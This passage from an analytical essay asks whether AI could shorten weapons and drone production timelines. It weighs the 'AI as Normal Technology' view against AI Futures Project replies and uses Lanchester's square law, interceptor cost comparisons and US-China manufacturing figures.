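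The 18 months after design could shrink to six, a threefold speed-up, without every machine running three times as fast. Perhaps six of those months pass while people wait for contracts, approvals and test reports. If AI and determined leaders removed those waits, the other 12 months would only need to be halved. A factory could do much of that by running day and night, and testers could fly 30 prototypes at once instead of five. But the factory would need more workers and parts, which could run short if every other weapons programme were speeding up too.

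### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence comes out of a fairly isolated laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and real-world use.

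Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars fits weapons well. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning required driving on real roads, where an accident could kill someone. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A targeting drone could likewise do well in tests and then fail in combat because of smoke, mud or an unfamiliar uniform.

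AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to install anything. It also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay in self-driving cars may reflect how much data those systems needed. Future AI could need much less.

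Doctors' use of chatbots is good evidence that a chatbot can spread quickly, as GenAI.mil has since done in the Pentagon, but it reveals little about drones, because a doctor needs only a phone and an internet connection. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this. It names the military, AI companies and governments as the three groups whose adoption matters most, but acknowledges "more barriers" where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It expects AI to help overcome these barriers by giving technical advice and getting officials to cut red tape.

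The point about aggressive adopters is stronger in wartime. According to Vision of Humanity, Russia has already fielded drones that use onboard Nvidia chips to identify targets without a human operator. A losing army will accept equipment that a peacetime safety board would reject, and its opponent may then feel forced to do the same. But even an army that skips safety reviews may still have to wait for manufacturing capacity, such as a battery plant.

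The two groups later found that they agreed on more than they had expected. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues that Narayanan and Kapoor also signed, defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", systems that could learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people. Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries gradually handing over tasks. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

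They disagree about whether strong AGI can come from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit its speed. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI begins to improve itself recursively. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

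Even if everyone agreed that strong AGI would be abnormal, *b* would remain open for weapons production. AI managers as good as the best humans could bring every programme up to the standard of the best human-run ones, such as the one that built 10,000 armoured vehicles in 18 months. That would be a dramatic improvement on Replicator, but to go much faster, the AI would need better machines or far more of them, and factories would first have to make those machines.

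Reliability could cause a further delay. Both groups thought it possible that AI would still be unsuitable in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance, because rare errors are hard to remove. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved much earlier, so its team would probably expect engineers to solve the reliability problem sooner, but an earlier date for strong AGI does not answer the question about factories.

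Measurements could help answer that question before superintelligence arrives. The two groups are working on ways to tell which of their futures is coming, and drone programmes could supply useful data. *b* is rising if the time from an approved design to the thousandth working drone keeps falling as managers rely more on AI, but not if better models produce more designs while companies still wait for motors.

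### Numbers, and a rival with factories

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether a technological lead would result in domination. In the case for racing, as the paper reconstructs it, AGI automates most labour, which brings overwhelming economic and technological superiority and, in turn, military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of such a race would completely dominate the losers. They point out that without complete domination, the other countries could resist together and might catch up in time.

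The number of weapons needed is one reason to share their doubt. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with better drones needs fewer of them, but the number falls only with the square root of their effectiveness. Against an opponent with four million drones, a side whose drones were each four times as effective would still need two million to match it. With the million drones the US Army wants by 2028, each would have to be 16 times as effective. At 100 times as effective, 400,000 would be enough. A large lead in design can therefore make up for smaller numbers, but only after factories have built several hundred thousand drones.

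Scharre doubts that the United States would have such a lead. CNAS (2026) introduces his essay by saying that the current age "will not afford the United States an advantage" in drones and AI. He argues that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones. He expects China's military to have equally capable models within months, and thinks AI already spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it. He also cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre thinks that how well a force uses its equipment usually matters more than a technological lead.

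Cheap weapons especially help the weaker side. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or less, so a defender using Patriots against Shaheds can spend more than 100 times as much as the attacker on each drone. Between the start of the war with Iran and June 2026, the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles. Better design could reverse the advantage. The Merops interceptor costs around $15,000, less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed, so a defender that could build Merops in large numbers would no longer have to spend more than the attacker on each interception.

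Scharre's claim about parity is weaker for the scenarios than for 2026. He describes models that companies sell to the public, but OpenBrain does not release its best models, so rivals cannot train on their answers. He accepts that holding back a model slows its spread. He also treats computing power as today's equivalent of manufacturing capacity and wants tighter export controls on chips, which makes sense only if the United States can keep some advantage.

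China's manufacturing advantage could cancel out a US lead in AI. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States. Suppose AI makes design 50 times faster in both countries, cutting it from 20 months to 0.4, but China gets that AI six months later. If testing, production and training take 18 months in the United States and 12 in China, both field a new drone 18.4 months after the United States gets the AI. If AI also makes those later stages three times faster in both countries, the United States finishes after 6.4 months and China after 10.4. An early lead in AI is therefore worth more if AI also speeds up testing, production and training, because otherwise the country with better factories can make up the lost time.

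Scharre hopes that export controls, restrictions on new models and action against copying could stretch a three-month American lead to 18 months. With the longer lead, in the version of the example where only design becomes faster, the first American units would receive their drones just as China got a comparable model. China would need another year to field its own drones.
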